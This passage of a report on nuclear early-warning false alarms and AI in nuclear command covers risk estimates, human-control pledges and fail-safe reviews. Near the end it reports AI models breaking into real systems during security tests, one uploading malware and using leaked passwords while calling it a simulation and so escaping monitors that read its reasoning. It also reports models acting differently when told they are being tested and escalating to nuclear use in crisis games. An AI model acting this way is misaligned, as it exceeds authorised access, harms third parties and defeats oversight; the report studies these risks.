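| Median if both sides keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both sides take forces off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. In the second version, the highest plausible risk is 5,000 times the lowest, so the model is compatible with both Tertrais's confidence and considerable alarm.

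Its weakest input is the chance that a leader would fire. The model's creators knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a warning, that of Yeltsin in 1995, and he did not launch. For events that have never happened, they used a standard formula that starts by treating every probability as equally likely. After *n* cases without a launch it gives an average of

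$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

With one case, the estimate is one in three. Few people who have studied Yeltsin's ten minutes would say he had a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war. The figure is that high because there is so little evidence, and it raises the mean.

Other inputs may be too low. The data allow for either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences in a year, but Colonel Odom had reported the third of 1978 by that June. Barrett and colleagues also assume that Soviet and Russian systems behave like American ones, and their model leaves out any path to disaster that nobody has described. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular values. Their finding about submarines deserves more attention than the headline risk, because it holds in both versions and has a clear cause. Longer flight times give officers more time to explain an alarm, which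 is the kind of slack that Perrow recommended.

Other estimates come out near 1% a year. Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* applies the methods of nuclear-plant engineers to deterrence, though he admits that they do not transfer easily. Barrett and colleagues report his figure as roughly 1% a year for nuclear war from all causes. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2018) combined crises, accidents and conventional wars, and found that the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years had been above 50%, or just over 1% a year if spread evenly. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2013 model took its crisis rate from Hellman and all of them draw on the same short history.

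### What 65 years without a war can prove

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is evidence too, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Take the 65 years from 1961 to 2025, the first full years in which the United States had missile-warning radar. If the chance of accidental war was the same in every year, *p*, the chance of getting through all of them was

$$(1-p)^{65}$$

Setting this equal to 5% gives

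$$p=1-0.05^{1/65}\approx 4.5\%$$

If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been constant and above about 4.5%, the chance of 65 years without one would have been less than 5%, so statisticians would reject a risk that high at 95% confidence. They could not reject any lower risk. The chance of 65 years without nuclear war is 27% at a yearly risk of 2%, 52% at 1%, and 94% at 0.1%.

Someone who initially thought annual risks of 1% and 0.1% equally likely would therefore now be only 64% confident in the lower figure, so the long peace does not settle the dispute between Tertrais and his critics. Over the next century, an annual risk of 1% would mean a 63% chance of accidental war, compared with about 10% for an annual risk of 0.1%.

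The risk also varied over time. If nearly all of it falls in crises as grave as the Cuban missile crisis, there has been one trial instead of 65. Surviving one such crisis rules out only a risk above 95% per crisis, at the same 95% confidence.

Another objection is that people can observe only a history they survived. If an accidental war would have left nobody to estimate the risk, anyone estimating it was bound to find a record without one, however dangerous the past had been. The record would then put no upper limit on the risk.

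The objection is correct in principle, but its force depends on how deadly the war would have been. Suppose that a nuclear war would have left a fraction *s* of the people who would otherwise be studying the question today. Writing *Q* for the chance of 65 quiet years, the chance that a surviving student finds a peaceful record is

$$\frac{Q}{Q+s(1-Q)}$$

If half would have survived, the upper limit rises from 4.5% to 5.5% a year, and if a tenth would have, it rises to 7.8%. The limit disappears only if *s* is zero, but many possible accidental wars would have left historians alive in Brazil or New Zealand. Some philosophers reject the correction. They compare the case to a prisoner who survives a firing squad and may reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it had he died.

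### Pelopidas and the meaning of luck

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, thinks the argument over probabilities overlooks luck. He calls an outcome lucky when it did not depend on the controls meant to secure it, either because they failed or because something else made the difference. He argues that officials and scholars tend to forget such cases and credit good outcomes to good management, which makes them overconfident about the next crisis.

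His standard case is the Cuban missile crisis, which the former secretary of state Dean Acheson said had ended well through "plain dumb luck". The science magazine Nautilus quotes the remark alongside the story of the Soviet submarine B-59. American ships were dropping depth charges to make the submarine surface. Two of its three senior officers took this for an attack and wanted to fire their nuclear torpedo, but the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Accounts of the conversation on board conflict, so it is unclear how near they came to firing. Arkhipov was the flotilla's chief of staff and could have been aboard one of its other submarines, where he would have had no say in the decision.

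Pelopidas's definition is useful because it can be applied to each incident separately. In June 1980 officers caught the error by comparing the display with the sensors, as the designers had intended, so luck played little part in the outcome. At Moorestown in 1962 the staff found their mistake only after the supposed missile should have hit Tampa. The check had failed, and the delay did no harm because nobody had acted in the meantime. Petrov's case lies in between. He was on duty because a colleague was ill, but officers above him would also have had to believe the alarm. Tertrais is therefore too sweeping when he dismisses luck, though luck does not explain every escape.

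Pelopidas, writing with Kjølv Egeland, has also attacked the numerical estimates. *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, on OUPblog, summarises their argument that useful risk analysis would need knowledge and foresight that nobody has in such a secretive field. They say that risk analysis also encourages leaders to think they can manage the danger indefinitely. It doesn't settle disputes either, since governments have cited "risk reduction" to support both deep cuts and new weapons. A state that depends on deterrence cannot want the risk to be zero, because deterrence relies on what strategists call "threats that leave something to chance".

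Pelopidas and Egeland are right that a yearly risk estimate with a range of several hundredfold cannot decide whether deterrence is worth its dangers. They go too far if they mean that models cannot help in choosing between precautions. Barrett and colleagues did not need to know the true level of risk to find that keeping submarines further away lowers it. Pelopidas and Egeland accept that particular measures, such as better crisis communications, can reduce risk, but they would prefer governments to adopt these openly as acts of restraint, without first trying to agree on an estimate of the risk.

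## Since 2018: plans and rules for artificial intelligence in nuclear command

Pelopidas and Egeland would like governments to adopt measures against nuclear risk openly, as acts of restraint. Four nuclear-armed states have done something similar for artificial intelligence (AI) by declaring that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises address the order to launch more clearly than the steps before it, in which programs sort sensor data and prepare information for commanders. The United States is introducing AI mainly in those earlier steps.

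Warning software has been partly automatic since the 1960s, but engineers wrote its rules by hand. Most current projects use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from many examples.

### Replacing isolated equipment with networks

In 2018 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, called for modernising the command system. Until 2019 the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks and IBM computers from the 1970s in a system that carries messages to the nuclear forces. These machines were slow and hard to repair, but they were also hard to hack because they had few connections to other systems.

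Hays writes in the January 2026 paper for the Federation of American Scientists that the Pentagon built many parts of the command system on analog technology and is only now converting them to digital. Hays expects the new equipment to be faster and better at exchanging data. But it will also have weaknesses in its software, radio links and supply chains that the old equipment did not have. The command system must also fit in with a Pentagon programme to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services.

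This conversion makes AI much easier to add. Once warning data travel over a shared network, a new program to analyse them can be installed as a software update. A faulty update can spread just as easily. In a similar way, one failing chip at NORAD sent false missile warnings to screens in Nebraska and Washington in 1980.

The head of Strategic Command leads the modernisation, but Hays finds that too many responsibilities are still divided among other organisations. In 1981, auditors made a similar complaint about the management of NORAD's computers.

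### What the United States uses and what it plans

American officials say more about the purposes of AI than about the programs. In October 2024 the head of Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, said that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage" and could help combine conventional and nuclear forces more effectively. In March 2025 he told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The command still needed data scientists, however, and had to "bridge the gap" to using AI in nuclear systems.

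A year later Cotton's successor said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes this statement and the one from 2024 in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

The 2026 statement is the strongest official claim that AI is already in use, but it does not establish that any machine-learning program handles live warning data. The commander was discussing a Pentagon drive for an "AI-first" workforce, and Strategic Command also analyses intelligence, writes war plans and runs an ordinary headquarters.

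| Function | What is public | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking missiles | Semi-automatic sensors, whose results officers interpret | In service |
| Analysing data at Strategic Command | The commander's statement of March 2026, which names no system | In use, but unclear for what |
| Removing false missile tracks | Machine-learning software by Northrop Grumman, a defence company | In development in 2024 |
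| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | A project of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon | Announced in September 2026 |
| Helping commanders decide faster | Cotton's statement of March 2025 | Intention |
| Noticing faulty sensors that need repair | Suggestions by researchers | Proposal |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how some of these programs would work. Northrop Grumman's software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that finds connections between sources that analysts might otherwise miss. Other programs could compare the infrared signal of a suspected launch with signals from earlier launches, or look for unusual readings that point to a broken sensor.

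Agahi thinks the search for broken sensors would be especially useful because technical failures have caused several false alarms. But in the two best-documented cases, in November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors were working and the computers caused the false alarms. A program that checked only the sensors would have found nothing wrong. To catch these errors, it would also have to compare the sensor data with the messages NORAD sent, as the repairs made in 1980 did without AI.

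Software that removes false tracks involves the same trade-off as the satellite's threshold, because it may also remove real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program wrongly rejects one real missile in 100. If each error were independent of the others, the chance of rejecting all the missiles in an attack by five would be

$$0.01^5=10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion. But five missiles of a new type would resemble each other and might differ from every example the program had learned from, so it could reject all five for the same reason. Engineers cannot rule out this common-cause failure by collecting more data, because the only examples come from tests, space launches and conventional wars.

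Officials have firmly ruled out letting a program decide to launch. Cotton told the senators that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Officials have left open the use of programs that assess an attack or rank the president's options, provided that people are involved. They also have not said publicly which programs use live warning data, how often those programs make mistakes, or whether an officer can still see a track that a program has rejected.

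### Russia, China, Britain and France

Much less is known about other countries. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial, Kimball asserts that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command. The claim is plausible, since all three want to process information faster, but Kimball identifies no Chinese or Russian system.

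Russia has not explained how much of the current version of Perimeter is automatic. It has also not publicly committed to human control, and President Putin's remarks about AI and Petrov in October 2026 did not amount to a commitment.

China is enlarging its arsenal. In July 2026 it tested a missile over the Pacific for the third time, after tests in the 1980s and in 2024, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. China is also building the satellites and radars it would need to launch on warning. Because much of this system is new, Chinese engineers could design it around AI from the start, while American engineers have to fit AI to older equipment. It is not publicly known whether Chinese engineers are doing this.

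Little is publicly known about how Britain and France use AI either. Both countries rely mainly on submarines, and neither has silo-based missiles that a first strike could destroy. They therefore have less reason than the United States or Russia to shorten the time between a warning and an order.

### What governments have promised

The promises differ in wording and legal force. Hays quotes the American texts. The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), makes its own demand and quotes what Britain, France, China and the United States had already affirmed.

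| Source of the promise or demand | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| American policy, published in 2022 and repeated in March 2025 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | A policy that a president can change |
| Section 1638 of the American defence law for fiscal year 2025 | The use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | A statement of policy in a statute |
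| Britain and France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | National policies |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, 16 November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | A political statement, not a treaty |
| Resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over" nuclear command systems | Not binding |

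In section 1638 Congress said that AI should not weaken three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the check that an order comes from the proper authority, and the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision. Congress did not mention warning or advice. The section is a statement of policy, so it states what Congress wants but does not forbid any particular program or set a penalty. In 2023 members of both parties had proposed a stricter law, which would have denied money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. That Congress ended without passing the bill.

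The American, British and French policies go further than Biden and Xi's statement because they include the word "informing". Warnings and lists of options inform a decision, so people must be involved in producing them. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself, so their statement would allow a program to issue the warning and draw up the options, as long as a president picked one.

### The United Nations vote and the autumn of 2026

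Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico put forward the United Nations draft resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

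The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. If so, China must have abstained, since it was not among the nine opponents.

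It seems odd that Britain, France and the United States voted against human control after promising it themselves. The text contains several likely reasons:

- It demands control over whole command systems, which is broader than control over decisions.
- It urges governments to publish their doctrines and to report voluntarily on how they put them into practice.
- It calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons "the only absolute guarantee" against their use.

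Britain and France did not oppose a wider resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5. They therefore probably objected to the nuclear text rather than to discussing AI at the United Nations. Russia and the United States opposed both resolutions.

Resolution 80/23 also put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026. In October the United Nations was launching an initiative on military AI in general, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

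At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. None of the parties has nuclear weapons, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), published by 95.5 WSB.

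New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House nevertheless suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. In November it was starting a project to look for measures that China and the United States might both accept.

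The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi supports this hope, but the 2025 vote counts against it. Nuclear-armed governments have promised human control in their own words but have been reluctant to accept other countries' wording or to explain how they keep the promise.

### What the pledges leave open

Jack Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he argued that the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons.

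Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible. The statement by Biden and Xi calls for humans to keep this authority, but AI enters through the hardware and software, where it can influence the decision even if no one gives it authority.

The American, British and French policies cover this earlier stage, but they do not specify how much a person must be able to do there. A "human in the loop" might be an officer who can examine the original sensor data and overrule the program, or one who has 30 seconds to accept its conclusion. If a program rejects a real missile track before anyone sees it, there is nothing for a person to approve. The Arms Control Association complains that governments have no agreed definitions of the principle and no way of holding each other to it.

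A pledge about nuclear systems may also not cover the conventional systems that feed them information. Agahi notes that the American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a CNN report about false intelligence from a military AI system during that war.

Such an error could matter even if the nuclear warning system itself used no AI. Under the rule Blair described, a false intelligence assessment and one false sensor alarm would have been enough for NORAD to issue a "high confidence" report. Outsiders do not know whether the present rule is similar.

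Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball's September editorial suggests some:

- The major nuclear-armed states would formally commit themselves, ideally in a binding agreement, to human control over any use of nuclear weapons.
- Their experts would discuss automatic "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block actions by AI that could lead to nuclear escalation.
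- Governments would move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

Each government would find it hard to verify another's firebreaks, because inspecting the software could expose its weaknesses. Giving up prompt retaliation would probably do the most good, even though it would not regulate AI, because officers would have time to check a program's conclusions against other evidence. American and Russian leaders have resisted this change for decades.

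### Fail-safe reviews

A government can look for dangerous faults in its own systems without waiting for a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Isabelle Williams, September 2026) describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. Reviewers examine nuclear weapons and related systems for ways they could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. They have to consider broken equipment, leaders who act on a false belief, and people who gain control without permission.

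The United States held such a review in the early 1990s under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in December 2021. Les Earnest's group had done similar work on the BOMARC missile in the late 1950s and found a dangerous fault before it caused an accident.

Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. Parnas and Smith had disputed the first and third for ordinary software in 1985. AI makes the problem harder because companies develop it largely outside government control, and because it interacts with many parts of the nuclear system instead of being a separate piece of hardware. Williams adds that developers of the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many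 nuclear operators do not understand the models.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore wants every nuclear-armed state to include AI in its reviews. It considers the usual debate about keeping a human in the loop important but insufficient, because it is unclear what human control means when leaders rely on AI assessments or have too little time to decide without them. Reviewers would first have to find out where AI is already in use, including in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting.

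Reviewers of a program that sorts missile tracks might test it on a type of missile that was not in its training data, or feed it false data as an enemy would. They could also switch it off during an exercise to see whether officers could still do the work without it. These tests would reveal more about human control than a written promise does.

A government can carry out reviews in secret and fix the problems they find without revealing weaknesses to an enemy. But this secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the reviewers were independent or whether officials followed their advice. A company might also refuse to let reviewers examine how it trained its model.

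Periodic review also suits equipment that stays the same for years, as much of the old command system did. If a supplier replaces its model every few months, the findings may soon describe a program no longer in use. The military would then have to repeat the tests before each update, or keep the reviewed version and forgo later improvements.

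## Since 2018: which lessons of the past carry over to artificial intelligence

Governments still have some time to apply the lessons of past false alarms before AI reaches the most sensitive parts of nuclear command. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published in June 2026, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 assessment, which had identified both opportunities and risks in the technology. They found that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in using AI for intelligence analysis, planning and office work. Some nuclear work continued, for example on protecting command networks from hackers. They described progress towards agreement on human control as modest.

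AI can also influence nuclear decisions from outside the command system. The retired general Jack Shanahan saw no evidence that any state meant to put AI directly into nuclear command. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he considered its use in neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems "all but certain", and warned that leaders might not know it was shaping their view of events.

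The old lessons come from hand-written programs, which differ from programs trained on data in ways that matter for nuclear warning. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to use as training data. When a trained program makes a mistake, engineers may find no faulty line of code to correct. An enemy who learns how it responds to inputs can also design false data to exploit those responses.

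### The case for using it

Optimists expect AI to reduce human error, check alarms better and give leaders more time. Agahi points out that analysts may be unable to keep up with the growing volume of satellite, radar and intelligence data during a crisis.

*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) made a more unusual proposal, a program that would generate arguments that an alarm was false. Sankaran thought AI would do little to speed up warning, because satellites and radars already report within seconds or minutes. The program would learn from past false alarms and search sources other than the sensors for evidence, to give a frightened leader reasons to wait.

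Such a program would have many false alarms to learn from, since NORAD held 147 conferences about possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980 and none concerned a real attack. A program that always output "false alarm" would have been right all 147 times, but it would miss every real attack. The designers would therefore have to add simulated attacks, which contain only what somebody has thought of, as Brian Cantwell Smith warned in 1985.

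The optimists' argument about time is stronger. In the earlier calculation for a 30-day crisis, doubling the decision time cut the chance of an alarm remaining unexplained at the deadline from 50% to about 2%. Software that halved the time needed to explain an alarm would have the same effect. It could do this without judging whether an attack was under way. In June 1980, for example, it would only have needed to show at once that the display and the sensors disagreed.

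### Human supervision after Petrov

People usually take Stanislav Petrov's story as proof that a human should stay in the loop. Governments have broadly accepted this. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia, that have promised human control "in some form", which is a looser test than a formal commitment.

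Miller (2021), then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that Petrov's case makes supervision look easier than it is. Petrov might not have doubted his computer if it had worked well for years, but it was new and faulty. Operators check a machine less as it proves more reliable, so Miller expected automation bias to be most dangerous in the most reliable systems. Programs that explain their reasoning might not help, because an explanation can make a machine seem more reliable than it is. Miller wanted officers to have time, other sources of information and rewards for vigilance, but conceded that they can hardly learn early warning from their mistakes.

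A calculation with invented numbers shows how far this argument goes. Let *e* be the chance that the machine makes an error, and *c* the chance that the officer catches it. The chance that an error gets through is

$$e(1-c)$$

A machine that errs a tenth as often can leave the officer and machine together only slightly safer if the officer trusts it more and catches fewer of its errors. Suppose an old machine errs once in 1,000 judgements and a wary officer catches 90% of the errors. That leaves ten uncorrected errors in every 100,000 judgements. If a new machine errs once in 10,000 judgements but a trusting officer catches only 10% of the errors, nine remain in every 100,000 judgements.

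No more errors get through than before, even if the officer stops checking altogether. More get through if the officer's vigilance declines by more than the machine improves. For example, if the new machine erred once in 5,000 judgements, nearly twice as many errors would get through as with the old one. So although Miller is right that reliability weakens supervision, a more reliable machine can still reduce the total risk.

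### What cadets did with wrong advice

Training may also make a difference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice, which the experimenters said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

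The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18% | 8% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

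These results complicate the usual warning that officers will trust machines too much. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% versus 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Both groups apparently rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, a pattern called algorithm aversion.

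The figures for algorithm aversion are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The comparison includes 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests that it counts cadets who were already right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that even the others may simply have been confident in their first answer.

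The difference in automation bias is more convincing, though training may not be the cause. The public's practice scores were little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after allowing for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. However, the two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers earning a small course bonus.

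The task was also easier to check than a missile warning, because participants had the aircraft in front of them, while a warning officer may have only processed data. The experiment could not measure what happens when a program wrongly gives no warning, for example because it has removed a real missile track. Military training also does not always encourage doubt. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system, and they shot down friendly aircraft.

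### When a test and reality look alike

After test data was mistaken for real attacks, NORAD moved its testing to a separate centre, but the danger remained. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, described a 2005 study of the American missile defence system, done shortly before deployment. The study used a method for finding possible accidents in which every part works correctly. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) used a fictional system to illustrate the kinds of problem the analysts had found.

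In one scenario, operators test the fire-control computer with simulated interceptors. If someone switches the launch station to live interceptors, the computer is not updated immediately, so for a short time a test command could reach a live launcher. The analysts found the problem in advance by asking how each command could become dangerous.

Machine learning makes this lesson harder to follow, because engineers would have to train a warning program on simulated attacks. They can keep test messages off live displays, but the simulations will still affect how the program classifies live data. If every simulated attack begins with hundreds of missiles, the program may learn to classify every small attack as a false alarm.

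NORAD made its tests safer by telling everyone about them, but a language model that knows it is being tested may behave differently. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war as a national leader. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half the prompts contained the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

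That sentence lowered the average willingness to start a war from about 21 to 7 on a scale of 100, and willingness fell in every model. The strongest influence had been the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models, but with the sentence added it was civilian deaths for 12 of them. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they all gave more weight to civilians. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, but the result suggests that examiners of a military model should make a test obvious to the staff and the connected equipment, and as hard as possible for the model to detect.

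In November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. In 2026, AI models made roughly the opposite mistake (the comparison is this report's own). Anthropic described in September how four of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described this as a simulation. Anthropic at first reported that the models seemed to have believed this, but later decided it had relied too much on what they wrote. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that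 the systems were real, Mythos 5 generally continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

In 1979 the officers looked for evidence that contradicted their screens and found it within six minutes, whereas Mythos 5 had evidence against its conclusion and explained it away. The two errors would also have different consequences for nuclear command. Mistaking a simulation for reality causes a false alarm, while mistaking reality for a simulation could mean ignoring an attack or using live weapons as if they were practice equipment. Ordinary software has already caused an accident of the second kind. Leveson describes a Navy pilot who followed instructions to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software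 selected a better-placed missile, which was live.

The old remedy of isolating test systems still works. Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated from the internet as planned.

### Independent confirmation and deliberate deception

Satellites and radars will still work on different physical principles, whatever software analyses their data. But if one learned program combines their data, a mistake in that program can affect how both are interpreted. Two separate programs may also share a weakness if engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks. Shanahan also warns that small errors could spread and grow as the output of one AI system becomes the input of another.

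Using one AI to check another creates a similar problem. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring programs would have caught the break-ins. Monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Their assessment was not independent confirmation, since it relied on the account of the model they were supposed to check. Another type of monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

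Deception, which played no part in most past false alarms, is a more serious difference. Sunlight misled the Soviet satellites by chance, but an enemy, or a third party hoping to start a war, can choose when to send false signals. In the earlier example with invented numbers, one alarm during a crisis meant a 27% chance of attack because the sensor gave a false alarm only once a year. If someone could fake an alarm on one day in 30 during the crisis, the same alarm would mean only about a 3% chance.

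Officers who did not know about the deception would still think the chance was 27%. If they did know, they might dismiss a real attack. A second sensor would help only if the deceiver could not fool it as well. When this lesson is carried over, the channels must therefore be not only unlikely to fail together by accident but also hard for the same enemy to corrupt.

### Decisions against a deadline

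AI can give leaders more time only if governments let them use the time it saves. If a program halves the time needed to explain an alarm and commanders then halve the time allowed for a decision, the risk in the earlier calculation returns to 50%. Shanahan describes another way AI could shorten decisions. If it reliably found submarines and mobile launchers, their owner could no longer count on them to survive and would have more reason to fire early.

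Deadlines also changed how language models behaved in a crisis game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

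| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Chose all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Never |

(The wins leave out the three games in which a model played against itself.)

GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. Without one, it usually held back and lost, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games, but it used them in every game with a deadline. The rules also gave each nuclear action a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally coming out one to three steps more severe than the player intended, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Twice in the games with a deadline, such an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice to all-out war.

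At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent became less aggressive only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

The rules explain part of this. A side gained territory by choosing a more severe action than its opponent, and a large enough lead won the game, so a side that made concessions while the other escalated lost territory. Payne finds the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming", but a human player who wanted to win might also have avoided them. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the change in GPT-5.2. Still, the games show that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another. This matters because officers would mostly need an AI adviser when time was short.

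### Predicting an enemy's intentions

No data could correct the KGB model's assumption that a stronger enemy might attack. Language models handle richer information and can explain their predictions, but they showed a related weakness in Payne's games. They often predicted their opponents well from past behaviour and failed when that behaviour changed, which is when a warning matters most.

In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might conceal a real strike, but gave this danger too little weight and predicted only another threat.

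The country named in a prompt can also affect a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They put different countries into the same situations and gave each prompt to eight models five times, with fixed options to choose from. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States.

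Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries do have different nuclear policies. But an analyst who asked such a model about North Korea's intentions might mistake a common assumption in its answer for new evidence.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Repeating a question reveals this instability but does not independently confirm the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

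False evidence is another problem. The KGB's Operation RYAN collected harmless items because Moscow had asked for signs of war. Shanahan warns that an adversary could now use AI to fabricate statements by leaders or flood the indicators that analysts watch. A program that counted each item as separate evidence would repeat the KGB's mistake much faster.

### What a crisis simulation can show

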